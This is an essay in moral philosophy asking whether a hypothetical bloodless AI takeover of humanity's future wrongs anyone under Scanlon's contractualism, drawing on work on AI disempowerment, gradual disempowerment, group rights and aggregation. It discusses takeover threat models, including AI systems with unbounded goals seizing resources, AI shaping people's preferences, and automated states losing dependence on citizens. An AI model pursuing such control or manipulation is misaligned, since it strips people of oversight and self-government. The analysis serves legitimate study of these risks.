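# Does humanity's loss of collective self-determination reduce to individual complaints?

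## The question: who can object if humanity loses control of its future?

Collective self-determination is a group's control over its own common affairs and future. Political philosophers mostly discuss it as something that nations have or want to regain. Humanity as a whole also has some of it, and a number of writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described ways in which humanity could lose it permanently. This possibility raises a problem for contractualism, a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and people can reject a principle only on their own behalf. Control over the future of the species seems to belong to the species, so it is not obvious that any one person can complain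 of losing it.

### The painless takeover

Fear of extinction has driven much of the debate about extreme risks from AI. A contractualist can easily explain why a takeover that kills people is wrong, since each victim has a strong objection to dying. To see how much the loss of control matters by itself, we have to consider a takeover that kills no one.

In a hypothetical case we can call the painless takeover, AI systems gain control of humanity's future when about 8 billion people are alive. Nobody dies, and living standards stay the same or rise. People keep or gain private liberties, such as choosing their work and friends, worshipping or not, moving about, and publishing what they like. But the AI systems now decide the large questions, such as what happens to the planet and what kind of civilisation there will be in a thousand years. No person or group, whether a would-be dictator or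 an electorate, can ever regain that control.

Human disempowerment can mean several things, and the painless takeover isolates one of them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power of AI systems over humans, "incapacitation" for the loss of people's power to build a good life for themselves (to get food and shelter, to form friendships), and "disenfranchisement" for the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The painless takeover is total and permanent disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Whether it is also domination depends on what one thinks domination requires. On a view that Bales takes from Philip Pettit, it is enough that the AI systems *could* interfere with people as they pleased, and in the painless takeover they could, even though they leave private life alone.

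Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, though he remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from the loss of democratic control. He also thinks that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. The puzzle about the painless takeover does not depend on how likely a takeover is, because the question is only who, if anyone, would have a complaint if it happened.

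### What it takes to reject a principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes the full version of Scanlon's formula, which holds that an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented at New York University in 2025, Scanlon treats a principle as a general claim that, in a certain kind of situation, certain facts are reason enough for anyone to act in a certain way, or even require it. "Keep your promises" is shorthand for a longer principle that allows exceptions, whose limits people have to judge.

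Scanlon tests principles rather than individual acts because people have to live with whatever others generally feel free to do. In *Contractualism*, Jussi Suikkanen imagines an act that mildly amuses the person who does it and does the victim trivial harm, but serious harm if others keep doing it to the same victim. Any single instance gives the victim little ground for complaint, but a principle permitting such acts gives some people strong grounds, because it condemns them to a lifetime of such treatment. Scanlon adds that people want assurance as well as good outcomes. A householder has reason to want strangers to stay out of her house, and also has reason to want to be confident that they will.

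For Scanlon, an objection to a principle must rest on a personal reason, a reason someone has because of how living under the principle would affect their own life. A personal reason offered as an objection is a complaint. Scanlon does not let anyone reject a principle for an impersonal reason, which rests on how good or bad an outcome is and not on its effect on any particular person. Derek Parfit used the name "individualist restriction" for the rule that only the personal reasons of single individuals can ground a rejection, and he urged Scanlon to drop it.

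The personal reasons that count are also generic, meaning that anyone in a given position has them, whatever their tastes and aims. Suikkanen's examples, taken from Scanlon, include bodily harm, being unable to rely on other people's promises, and having no control over one's own body. For the takeover, the question is therefore what any permanently disenfranchised human being would have reason to object to, which a poll of how many people mind would not settle.

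Even if everyone were happy under AI rule, they might still have had grounds to refuse it. Suikkanen points out that some people think so little of their own interests that they accept bad treatment without protest. A theory that took their acceptance at face value would permit anyone to mistreat them. That is why the contractualist formula concerns what people could reasonably reject, not what they do reject.

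A complaint cannot simply be that an act is wrong or violates a right, because Scanlon wants the theory to explain wrongness and rights, so it cannot start by assuming them. He gives the example of a man whose organ would give someone else more years of life than he would lose by giving it up. The man may well have a right to keep it, but citing that right at this stage assumes what needs explaining. In the same way, nobody can reject the takeover just by citing humanity's right to govern itself. Suikkanen notes that people may rely on what other moral principles entitle them to, provided those principles are not themselves at issue. Here, the entitlement to a say in humanity's future is itself at issue.

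But a complaint need not be about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a lawn that will survive as long as 90 per cent of people keep off it. If the rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, everyone else may object, even if the rule they prefer bans everyone. That rule would make them no more comfortable, but the existing one disrespects them by treating race as a reason to favour some people over others. This matters for the painless takeover, in which nobody loses well-being.

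Scanlon builds morality around objections of this sort because he thinks a moral theory must explain not only which acts are right and wrong but also why anyone should accept its results as authoritative, both as limits on what one may do and as limits on what one may demand of others. He argues that living with people on terms one can justify to each of them is attractive, and that everybody has reason to want to live this way. If somebody complains about how a principle affects her, one can tell her that its justification took her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Some critics, including Nicholas Southwood, find this insufficiently fundamental, and Scanlon answers that he does not see how to go deeper. He regards claims about reasons as the bedrock, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand". His explanation requires a person to whom one can give the justification, and it is much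 less clear that one can give a justification to humanity.

### Jones and the football match

The comparison of complaints is easiest to see in a case of Scanlon's that does not involve AI. Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped in the transmitter room by equipment that has fallen on his arm. His hand is crushed, and he is getting repeated, agonising electric shocks. To free him, the station must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour to run. His injury will not get worse if the station waits until the match ends. Scanlon expects readers to think that Jones should not have to wait. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage on a blog during that summer's tournament and judged, presumably as a joke, that it fails as an appeal to commonly held moral convictions.

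Suppose for illustration that an hour of shocks is a burden of 1,000, missing fifteen minutes of the match is a burden of 1, and a million people are watching. If we add burdens across people, the viewers' total of 1,000,000 outweighs Jones's 1,000, and he stays where he is, as he would with any audience above a thousand. If we compare complaints person by person, Jones's burden of 1,000 outweighs each viewer's burden of 1, so his complaint prevails however many people are watching.

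Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, explains why we can't reply to Jones by citing the viewers' total enjoyment. Nobody experiences that total, so nobody can tell him how disappointing it would be to go without it. The most any viewer can say is that she would miss a quarter of an hour of football.

In the 2025 paper, Scanlon revises part of this view. He calls strict one-against-one comparison a mistake because anyone considering whether to reject a principle must take account of all the opposing reasons, and these can add up. A man alone on a rock with the tide rising cannot reasonably reject a principle that sends the only boat to five people on another rock. Jones's claim still prevails, but for a different reason. The station may have led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, but his pain undermines any obligation to them on that basis, leaving no reasons on their side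 to add up.

Scanlon keeps the requirement that a reason for rejecting a principle belong to one person. He says many small reasons may together match a large one without their sum being anyone's reason to reject the principle. So it matters which side bears the small burdens. In the transmitter room they fall on people who want the principle to stand, but in the painless takeover they would fall on people who want to reject it, and Scanlon does not let those people's burdens combine into a single ground for rejection.

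### Three claims that are hard to hold together

For the takeover to wrong anyone, some agent has to be responsible for it. That might be the AI systems themselves, if they can weigh reasons, or the people who built and released them knowing what would follow. Either way, the principle under examination roughly permits an agent to bring about permanent AI control of humanity's future, provided that nobody dies, becomes poorer or loses private liberty. The difficulty comes from three claims about this principle.

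1. The painless takeover wrongs people.
2. An act wrongs people, in the contractualist sense, only if some individual has a complaint strong enough to reject any principle that permits it.
3. No individual loses much in the painless takeover.

Individuals lose little in the painless takeover. They still decide what sort of lives to lead and what sort of people to be, but they lose their influence over the course of civilisation. An equal share of that influence would have been one part in 8 billion, and most people never had an equal share. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that the loss of autonomy is a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate. But the autonomy it describes includes self-authorship, a person's forming of her own desires, among them what Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, or desires about what to want. People in the painless takeover keep that ability.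 The argument is a strong objection to a comfortable life in which AI systems had taken over people's own choices, but it would need further support to be an objection to the painless takeover.

The three claims do not strictly contradict each other, since a small complaint can win if nothing weighs against it. If the takeover left everyone exactly as well off as before, a slight loss might be enough to reject the principle. But suppose the takeover brought the only possible cure for a disease that would otherwise have killed one particular woman. She has a very strong reason to want the principle to stand, and next to it the loss of an eight-billionth of a say looks as minor as the viewer's fifteen minutes. Even without her, a contractualist who relied on the slight complaint would be left with the odd view that permanently ending human self-government is wrong in the way that a pointless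 pinprick is wrong.

Scanlon's method leaves open which claim should be given up. He begins with judgements that seem true on reflection. Where they conflict with the theory, he is prepared to revise the judgement, revise the account of which reasons count, or, in the end, give up the theory. It helps to distinguish the holder of a claim from its object, meaning what the claim is to, because a single person might hold a claim to something that people can only have together.

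Each person may lose a share of control over the common future, or a protection that came with it, and this loss may matter more than the size of the share suggests. Or each may lose a part in joint authorship, the relation people have to something that expresses their shared intentions. The claim may instead belong to a group, either because people hold it together and no one holds it alone, or because humanity is a single entity with its own moral standing. The end of human self-government may also be impersonally bad, which would give us a serious reason to prevent it that doesn't depend on anyone having a complaint. Finally, the painless takeover may wrong no one, and people may believe it does because they more readily imagine painful takeovers.

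## What it is for humanity to govern itself, and to stop

A group governs itself when its common affairs go the way they do because its members decided they should, through some process they take part in. Self-government is about who decides, and it is easily confused with how free the members are in their own lives, how well someone looks after them, or how much they affect the world.

Individual autonomy is a person's control over her own life. Gosepath (2022), in *Collective and Individual Self-Determination*, says that it means, among other things, that others do not control her without sufficient justification or ignore her without good reason. Gosepath points out that citizens can each govern their shared world as they govern their own lives only while they all agree. If two citizens want different things, at least one of them will not get her way. A voter on the losing side of a referendum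 lives in a self-governing country, but the decision was not hers. Gosepath therefore prefers to defend democracy as an equal distribution of the means of political influence. A person can also have individual autonomy without a share in collective self-determination, as when a foreigner in a liberal country runs her own life as she likes but has no vote there.

Self-government is also different from good government. Gosepath says that popular sovereignty requires political power to be exercised by the people, not only for them. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) compares three theories of why decolonisation was morally required. The instrumentalist theory holds that it was required because the colonial powers governed their subjects unjustly. If that were the whole reason, the people of a colony with honest courts and good schools would have had no claim to independence.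 Stilz favours an associative view, which appeals to people's interest in taking part in political projects that they share and value. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with the painless takeover may want to ask whether they would say the same of a well-run colony. The comparison is imperfect, because colonial rule involved the insult of one people treating another as unfit to rule itself, and AI rule might not.

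Finally, people can have enormous effects on the future without controlling it. In the painless takeover, the people who built the AI systems changed the course of history more than anyone before them. Bales mentions a case in which humanity dies out but leaves a plan that AI systems carry out. He says humanity would, in a sense, still be directing civilisation. But nobody would be left to revise the plan. A rough test for control is whether the course of events would change if enough people changed their minds and acted on it. This test can mislead, because AI systems might shape people's beliefs and preferences so that people only ever wanted what the systems had already chosen.

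### The locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example of a group that lacks a freedom each of its members has, in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983). Ten people are in a room with one locked door and a single heavy key. Whoever takes the key to the door can leave, but the door opens only far enough for one person, then closes, and nobody inside can open it again. Nobody takes the key or stops anyone else from taking it, so each of the ten is free to leave as long as the others stay, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen was answering the claim that workers under capitalism are free because any of them could rise out of the working class. He replied that even if each of them could, they could not all do so.

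Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares this room with one that all ten people can leave, one after another. The second room seems to have more freedom, but each individual can walk out of either room, so adding up each person's options may show no difference. One response is that groups have freedoms of their own, which we must count separately. Schmidt prefers to keep adding up individual freedom and to improve the account of what makes an individual free. In Cohen's room, any of the nine others could lock a prisoner in for life, and he could prevent this only by locking them in first. On Pettit's republican view of freedom, such power makes him less free even if nobody uses it.

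Schmidt's solution must not imply that people are unfree whenever they cannot all do something at once. John Gray objected to Cohen that the subscribers to a telephone system cannot all use it at once, yet nobody thinks the system makes them unfree. Schmidt can agree, because no subscriber has much power over another. Blocking a line would take many of them calling at the same time, and they rarely coordinate. So Schmidt explains what is wrong in the locked room, which looked like a fact about the group, by what is wrong with each prisoner's position.

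We cannot simply apply this to the painless takeover, because the loss there has the opposite structure. Suppose the door is unlocked but so heavy that it takes all ten people to push it open. If somebody welds it shut, the group loses a power, but each person can still do everything they could do alone before. Voting often works like this. In an assembly of 101 members, any 51 can pass a bill, but no one member can pass it alone, and a single vote changes the result only when the other hundred split evenly.

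Control over the course of civilisation is also a power that people can only have together. In Cohen's room, each member has a freedom that the group lacks. In the painless takeover, people can still do everything they could do separately, but they lose the ability to do something they could only do together. A complete list of each person's private liberties would therefore omit the loss, which is partly why no individual seems to lose much.

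### Who holds a claim, and what the claim is to

An individual can have a complaint about losing something that only a group can do. Nobody can sing a piece in four parts alone, but if the council closes the only hall in which a choir can sing, each singer has a complaint of their own. So even though only a group can govern itself, it does not follow that only the group can complain when it no longer does.

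Schmidt makes a similar point about Tim, who skates in a formation team. Tim cannot skate in formation unless the others join him, but the freedom to take part is still his, and Schmidt counts it in Tim's own total. If we describe the heavy door this way, each of the ten did lose something when somebody welded it shut, because each could have helped to open it and now cannot.

Political philosophers draw a related distinction between group and individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one held by a group as a group, rather than by its members individually. A citizen's right to vote is an individual right. She has it because she belongs to a state, but an official who turns her away from the polling station violates her right, and the state has no complaint. Even a right reserved for members of a minority can be individual, such as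 a right to fish in certain waters that each member of an indigenous people holds personally.

The encyclopedia's first example of a group right is the right of a nation or people to determine its own affairs. If there is such a right, it is not the sum of the members' rights to run their own lives. But each member might also have her own claim that the nation should govern itself, and the associative view that Stilz defends suggests how. Stilz writes that individuals have "maker" interests in participating in shared political projects that they value. Each of these interests belongs to one person, even though the project needs many people.

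So the fact that humanity's self-government is collective does not settle who can complain about losing it. An individual may have a claim to something collective, and humanity may also have claims as a group, though those would need a separate argument. The distinction shows only that individual complaints are possible, not that they are strong or that everyone has one. The tenor has lost an activity he took part in. A stranger who never sang with the choir and merely thinks the world is better with choirs in it has not lost anything in the same sense. People have individual complaints about the takeover only if they are more like the tenor than the stranger.

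### Which kind of power goes

Bales's three kinds of disempowerment rest on two ideas of power: power over others and power to do things. One party has power over another, roughly, to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. Such power need not disempower anyone. In an example Bales borrows from Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Only illegitimate power over others counts as domination. Power to do things is the capacity to perform a broad range of actions, and incapacitation takes away the part of that capacity that people need to live well.

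He separates the two because one party's gain is not always another's loss. Whenever somebody dominates, somebody else is dominated, but a researcher who cures cancer may gain a great deal of power to do things, and so may the patients who recover. It is therefore a mistake to argue that humans must lose power because AI systems will become powerful, since the systems may become much more capable without taking anything from anyone. Bales thinks that people are most likely to lose out if some systems have goals with no natural limit in time or scale, because such systems have reasons to gather as many resources as they can and to direct civilisation towards their ends.

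In a footnote, Bales connects disenfranchisement to a third idea of power, also from Allen. This is power with others, the ability to act together for shared ends. The ten people have this power over the heavy door, and it comes closest to what the painless takeover removes.

But disenfranchisement differs from the loss of collective self-determination. Bales defines disenfranchisement so that human influence can take any form, including "the dictatorial whims of a single human". Suppose that one woman, with obedient AI systems, gains permanent control of the world and runs it exactly as the AI systems do in the painless takeover. On Bales's definition, she has not disenfranchised humanity, but humanity has stopped governing itself. Everyone else is in almost the same position as under AI rule. If the two takeovers seem equally objectionable, we probably object to people losing any say in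 how they are governed. If AI rule seems much worse, we may care about something else, such as whether members of our species are in charge, and it is harder to see which individual has a complaint about that.

In the second case, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and continues to run its own affairs, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galactic civilisation. Bales counts this as a large degree of disenfranchisement, because people have no say in the broadest course of civilisation, but he leaves it somewhat open whether it is a kind of disempowerment. Whether humanity loses self-determination depends on whether distant stars are among its own affairs, which is not obvious. A small country with a much larger neighbour can still govern itself, as long as the neighbour doesn't decide what happens inside it. The painless takeover doesn't raise this uncertainty,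 because there the AI systems decide what happens to the Earth itself.

### Losing control without a takeover

Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity might lose control without anyone seizing it. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting. But these systems also cannot function without people, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this often matters more. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to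 believe in it and pass it on, which limits the damage it can do.

If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence disappears. Firms that insist on human decisions lose out to firms that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. Automated security forces do not refuse orders. Elections might continue and the winners might take office, but they would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law.

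Attempts to repair the damage can move it elsewhere. If the state taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This can happen without anyone plotting against humanity, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their influence shrinks. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. If relative disempowerment became permanent and went no further, it would leave people in the same position as the painless takeover. Kulveit and colleagues doubt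 that it would stop there and warn that it could plausibly end in extinction.

This argument rests on a mechanism that nobody has yet observed at full strength. The authors say that the effect of depending on people is hard to notice because we have never seen a society without it. Rentier states are only a partial precedent, since they still need human police and civil servants. But even if the argument is not a reliable forecast, it shows that the formal procedures of self-government can survive the loss of control. A country might hold elections on schedule and still fail the test of whether changing enough people's minds would change what happens.

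The gradual route also makes it harder to say what a contractualist should object to. In a seizure of power, some agent ends human control, but here thousands of firms and governments each hand over a few decisions, and perhaps no single handover does anyone noticeable harm. Scanlon tests principles rather than separate acts, so we can ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets everybody hand over decisions whenever it benefits them, given where that leads. But the objection would still have to be some individual's. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment in the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. They describe this as humanity's loss and do not say how it would harm any particular person.

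### Whether humanity has anything to lose

So far we have assumed that humanity has some control over its future. A sceptic can reply that humanity has never governed itself, so AI systems cannot take that power away. There is no world government and no procedure by which 8 billion people decide anything together, and many of them live under rulers they did not choose and cannot remove.

Some accounts of groups support the sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter French distinguishes mere collections, such as people waiting at a bus stop, from organisations with rules, offices and ways of making decisions. Adina Preda holds that only groups with collective decision procedures can act intentionally as groups. Schmidt reports Frank Hindriks's view that only groups that can make decisions as agents are free or unfree. On these views, humanity seems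 closer to a mere collection than to an organisation.

Self-government may not require one body that decides for everyone. If it did, the sceptic would be right, and humanity would lose no more in the takeover than the prospect of such a body. But that standard would make a world government under which everybody was permanently outvoted on something they cared about look better than many independent democracies, and it is hard to believe that humanity governs itself less because Norway and Uruguay make their own laws. Nations also have trouble meeting strict standards. *Refining the Political Autonomy Account* (Stilz 2019) considers whether collective self-determination is possible in a mass society where each citizen has only negligible influence, and whether it requires democracy at all.

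Humanity's control is currently dispersed among states, markets and cultures. People make nearly all the decisions, but it doesn't follow that humanity decides the outcome. In an arms race, each government chooses its own weapons, and the result may be one that none of them wanted. Sometimes, though, dispersed decision-makers do change course together. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production of those chemicals later fell steeply. By the rough test of control, humanity governs itself only on some questions and at some times.

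Most of the self-government people have is in nations, provinces and towns. A Danish voter who lost her say in Denmark would lose something real, even if humanity as a whole had never controlled anything. Her claim may also be easier to explain than humanity's. Maguire (2024) argues in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality* that co-nationals have a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs because their relationship is valuable in itself. Eight billion people, most of whom will never meet or hear of one another, may have no such relationship. In that case, Maguire's argument would support a claim against AI rule for nations but not for humanity.

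This leaves the people who have no say even in their own country. They may have lost nothing they were using, but they do lose the capacity to organise later. Poles lived without an independent state for long periods, and people generally think of Poland as one nation throughout. Ensuring that there could never be a Polish state again would have been a further injury. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains them. A woman living under a dictatorship today has no vote, but she and her neighbours might one day get one, which the painless takeover would make impossible. Humanity would likewise lose the chance to build common institutions.

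How much such a capacity is worth depends on whether anyone would have used it. Suppose the ten people behind the heavy door detest one another and have never tried to push it together. When somebody welds it shut, they lose little if they would never have tried, but a lot if they were likely to try within a year or two. Humanity may be unlikely to organise itself in any given decade, but a permanent takeover removes the chance in every future decade, and over centuries that chance could be considerable. Looking further ahead makes the loss larger, but a smaller share of it falls on people now alive, because most of those who would have used the chance have not been born. This is a problem for explaining the loss in terms of individual complaints.

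## What the individualist restriction rules out

When a loss is small for each person but falls on billions of people over many centuries, the natural way to explain why it matters is to add up the individual losses. The individualist restriction in Scanlon's contractualism rules this out. Philosophers have stated the restriction in more than one way, and Scanlon has changed his mind about how much it excludes. Whether the painless takeover is a problem for contractualism depends partly on which version we use.

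### Two rules and three objections

In his 2016 talk *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit describes two limits on the grounds for rejecting a principle. Under the individualist restriction, we must appeal to what the principle implies "only for ourselves and for other single people". Under the impersonalist restriction, we cannot appeal to how good or bad an outcome is impersonally.

On Parfit's wording, a mother could reject a principle because of what it does to her son, as long as she appeals only to its effects on him. Scanlon's wording in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* is a little stricter, since it requires a personal reason of the individual who rejects the principle. The difference rarely matters, because the son could usually object for himself.

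Together, the two rules exclude three objections to the painless takeover. One is that 8 billion small losses amount to a large one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that an argument could add up losses in two ways, and that the restriction excludes both. Someone might include the numbers in her own claim, by complaining that the takeover harms her and billions of others. Or she might add separate claims together before comparing them with those on the other side.

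The individualist restriction also excludes the objection that humanity itself has lost something, because humanity is not a single individual. This objection need not involve adding up individual losses. Someone who believes that nations have a claim to independence may think the claim is just as strong for a nation of 300,000 people as for one of 300 million. Conversely, a utilitarian adds up everybody's happiness without supposing that groups have claims of their own. John Stuart Mill wrote that the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons", but Scanlon replies that it is not clear the aggregate has a good at all.

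Finally, someone might object that the world is better when human beings run their own affairs. Scanlon accepts that outcomes can be better or worse in this way and that people can have strong reasons to care about them. For example, a person may have every reason to want war or famine to end in some distant part of the world, even though this does not benefit her. But she cannot reject a principle on that basis. Likewise, someone may care a great deal whether humanity governs itself and still have no complaint about the takeover, unless she can show how it affects her own life.

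### Why Scanlon accepts the rules

Scanlon's main reason for the individualist restriction is that contractualists are trying to justify principles to each person, which means looking at a principle from her position and asking what it would mean for her. If we tell her that the gains to other people add up to a very large total, we are describing the outcome rather than answering her. Parfit agrees that justifiability to each person is an appealing idea and that it gives the restriction some support.

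The restriction also separates contractualism from utilitarianism. It allowed Scanlon, in his 1998 book, to conclude that Jones should be freed from the transmitter room however many people were watching the match. He called the restriction central to the guiding idea of contractualism.

Scanlon's defence of the impersonalist restriction is closer to a definition. He uses contractualism to describe only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to each other. Grounds for rejecting a principle correspond to the kinds of concern that we owe to individuals, and impersonal reasons are by definition not among these. Scanlon thinks that other things can still matter morally. He says that we have reason to prevent and relieve the pain of animals, and that it is a moral fault to ignore it, even though only rational beings can accept or reject principles. So a contractualist who follows both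 rules may still think it terrible for human self-government to end, but she can't present this as somebody's complaint.

### Parfit's case for dropping both

Parfit thinks the defence by definition proves too little. If "wrong" just means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula is a tautology that everyone can accept, whatever their moral beliefs. To make a substantive claim, Scanlon must hold that acts his test disallows are therefore wrong in other senses too, such as being blameworthy or giving others reason for indignation. But no definition can show that the badness of an outcome is irrelevant to whether an act is blameworthy.

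Parfit's main example concerns future people. A community chooses between two energy policies, one of which is somewhat better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. Choosing that policy seems wrong, but it is hard to find anyone who can complain. The choice affects which people meet and when they have children, so the people alive in a century would not have existed under the other policy. Their lives are worth living, so the policy has not burdened them. The people who would have lived better lives under the other policy never exist, and Parfit thinks we cannot appeal to the reasons of merely possible people. He concludes that those of us who exist should be able to reject a principle permitting this choice because it would make things go much worse.

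The same reasoning applies to the takeover. A few generations of AI rule would probably change who is born, and before long nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives are comfortable, they can't complain that the takeover made them worse off. This matters because most people who would ever live under AI rule have not been born.

But Parfit sets aside complaints unrelated to well-being, and future people might have one. A child whose parents met only because both were slaves owes her existence to slavery, but she can surely still object to it. People born under rulers whom nobody can ever remove might have a similar, though much weaker, objection. Parfit's argument therefore shows that future people cannot complain of being worse off under AI rule, but it leaves open whether they can complain of the rule itself.

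Parfit argues against the individualist restriction with a case in which Jack and many other people are 25 and will die at 30 without treatment. Doctors can either give Jack alone 40 more years, so that he lives to 70, or give Jack and all the others 5 more years each. On the view Scanlon held in 1998, the doctors ought to treat only Jack even if there are a million others, because nobody's loss of 5 years is as serious as Jack's loss of 40. Parfit calls this clearly false. He thinks the doctors should give everyone the 5 years even if there are only six or seven others.

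Parfit uses the case to argue that Scanlon has misunderstood where utilitarians go wrong. On Parfit's account, they are right to count how many people receive benefits but wrong to ignore how those benefits are distributed. If Jack would otherwise die at 30 and twenty others at 70, it would be plausible to give Jack 40 more years rather than give each of the others 5 more, because he would be so much worse off than they are. Parfit therefore wants contractualists to give people stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are, and to let each of the many cite the total benefit, "speaking on behalf of this group".

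This would change less for the takeover than it may seem to. Parfit would let a person cite the sum of everyone's losses, but she is still an individual, and the sum is still made up of individuals' losses. He doesn't suggest that a group could object to losing something that none of its members had lost. He also stresses that each person's benefit in his case is significant, at five years. If each person loses very little in the takeover, it is not clear that he would let anyone cite the total.

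### One against one

In his 1998 book, Scanlon interpreted reasonable rejection in what he now calls a "strictly bilateral" way. To decide whether someone can reject a principle, we compare her reason for rejecting it only with the strongest reason that anyone else has on the other side.

This leads to trouble in rescue cases. Suikkanen describes two sinking boats, one carrying A and the other carrying B and C, and a rescuer who can reach only one of them. Most people think the rescuer ought to save B and C. But neither B nor C has a stronger reason to want to be saved than A does, so neither can reject a principle that lets the rescuer save A instead. Worse, the test may require the rescuer to toss a coin, as the philosopher John Taurek recommended in 1977. A can complain of certain death if the rescuer simply decides to save B and C, but nobody can complain of more than a one-in-two chance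 of death if the rescuer tosses a coin.

Scanlon had tried to avoid this with a tie-breaking argument. A's and B's claims balance, and C can then complain that the rescuer is deciding as if C were not there. Michael Otsuka objected that C's only personal reason is her reason to want to be saved, which is no stronger than A's. Zhang adds that the rescuer could take account of C's presence by holding a lottery that gives the larger group a better chance. C would also have the same complaint whether the rescuer left behind two people or a billion, although leaving the billion seems worse.

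Unequal harms raise a further problem. Most of us would let one person die to prevent enough cases of permanent paraplegia, so Scanlon has to allow that several paraplegias can together balance a death. Zhang asks what then stops a large number of headaches from balancing a death. Scanlon answered in 1998 that only some harms are serious enough to be "relevant" to a death. Zhang objects that he didn't explain what makes a harm relevant or why an individualist may count relevant harms.

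Scanlon now accepts Otsuka's point and thinks he underestimated the problem by treating it as merely a conflict with common sense. If moral principles must be justifiable in a way that takes everyone's reasons into account, a test that ignores all but the strongest opposing reason does not meet that requirement. C's protest was a good reason to abandon the bilateral test, though not an extra reason to reject the principle.

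### Other people's reasons as costs

To replace the test, Scanlon has to let the number of people affected matter while still requiring that each reason for rejecting a principle belong to one person.

His answer starts from how reasons add up for one person. A father is deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife wants help with a project, and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Either request alone might not be enough reason for him to go home, but the two together might be. The reasons come from two people, but he has to consider both.

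The man alone on his rock is in a similar position when he considers rejecting a principle that sends the only boat to the other five. Contractualism already requires him to consider each of their reasons, so for him they add up, as the father's did, and together count against his rejecting the principle.

To explain why this is unacceptable, Scanlon borrows an idea that Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar developed in slightly different forms. Reasons of the same kind and strength can counterbalance each other. The man's reason to want to be saved counterbalances that of one of the five. Nothing counterbalances the reasons of the other four, so it would be unreasonable for him to reject the principle. This argument doesn't require combining five deaths into one larger evil, or anyone experiencing the total.

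So far, this shows only that the rescuer may save the larger group. To show that he must, Scanlon needs someone in that group to be able to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller one, and the individualist restriction makes this difficult. Suppose four people are on one rock and three are on another, and Wendy, one of the four, wants to reject a principle permitting the rescuer to save the three. The three people's reasons against rejecting it add up, but Wendy cannot add her companions' reasons for rejecting it to her own, because they are not her personal reasons. If that were all, the larger group would be at a disadvantage however many people were in it.

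Scanlon solves this by counting the companions' reasons when estimating how Wendy's rejection of the principle would affect others. If her objection succeeds, the three will die, but her three companions will live, and a fair estimate has to include both effects. Her companions' reasons therefore counterbalance those of the people on the other rock, and her own reason is sufficient because nothing remains against it. Being with other people makes Wendy's rejection of the principle less burdensome to others, but it does not give her a stronger reason to want to be saved.

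The same is true of each of the four, so a rescuer who saves the three wrongs all four individually. If there had been forty, he would have wronged more people, but none of them more seriously. Scanlon expects some readers to find this convoluted, and it is a roundabout way to conclude that a rescuer should save more lives. But it keeps to the rule that every ground for rejection belongs to some individual.

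### Which reasons can add up

If reasons always added up in this way, a large enough football audience could outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon avoids this conclusion by holding that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision, and he now gives a fuller account of relevance than he did in 1998. Relevance depends on how much is at stake for each person, what is being decided, and how the people involved are related. The viewers' interest in uninterrupted football is relevant when the station is scheduling routine maintenance, so the station should choose the time when the fewest people are watching. That interest is not relevant when a technician is getting electric shocks.

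Scanlon admits that relevance is, broadly speaking, a moral question. He doesn't think this makes his theory circular, as long as contractualists can settle such questions by their own method, but he says it weakens the theory's power to explain morality in terms of something else. He also has no general account of how many smaller burdens equal a larger one. To compare deaths with cases of paraplegia, for example, we would need to know how many cases of paraplegia can counterbalance one death. He points out that other theories face this problem too.

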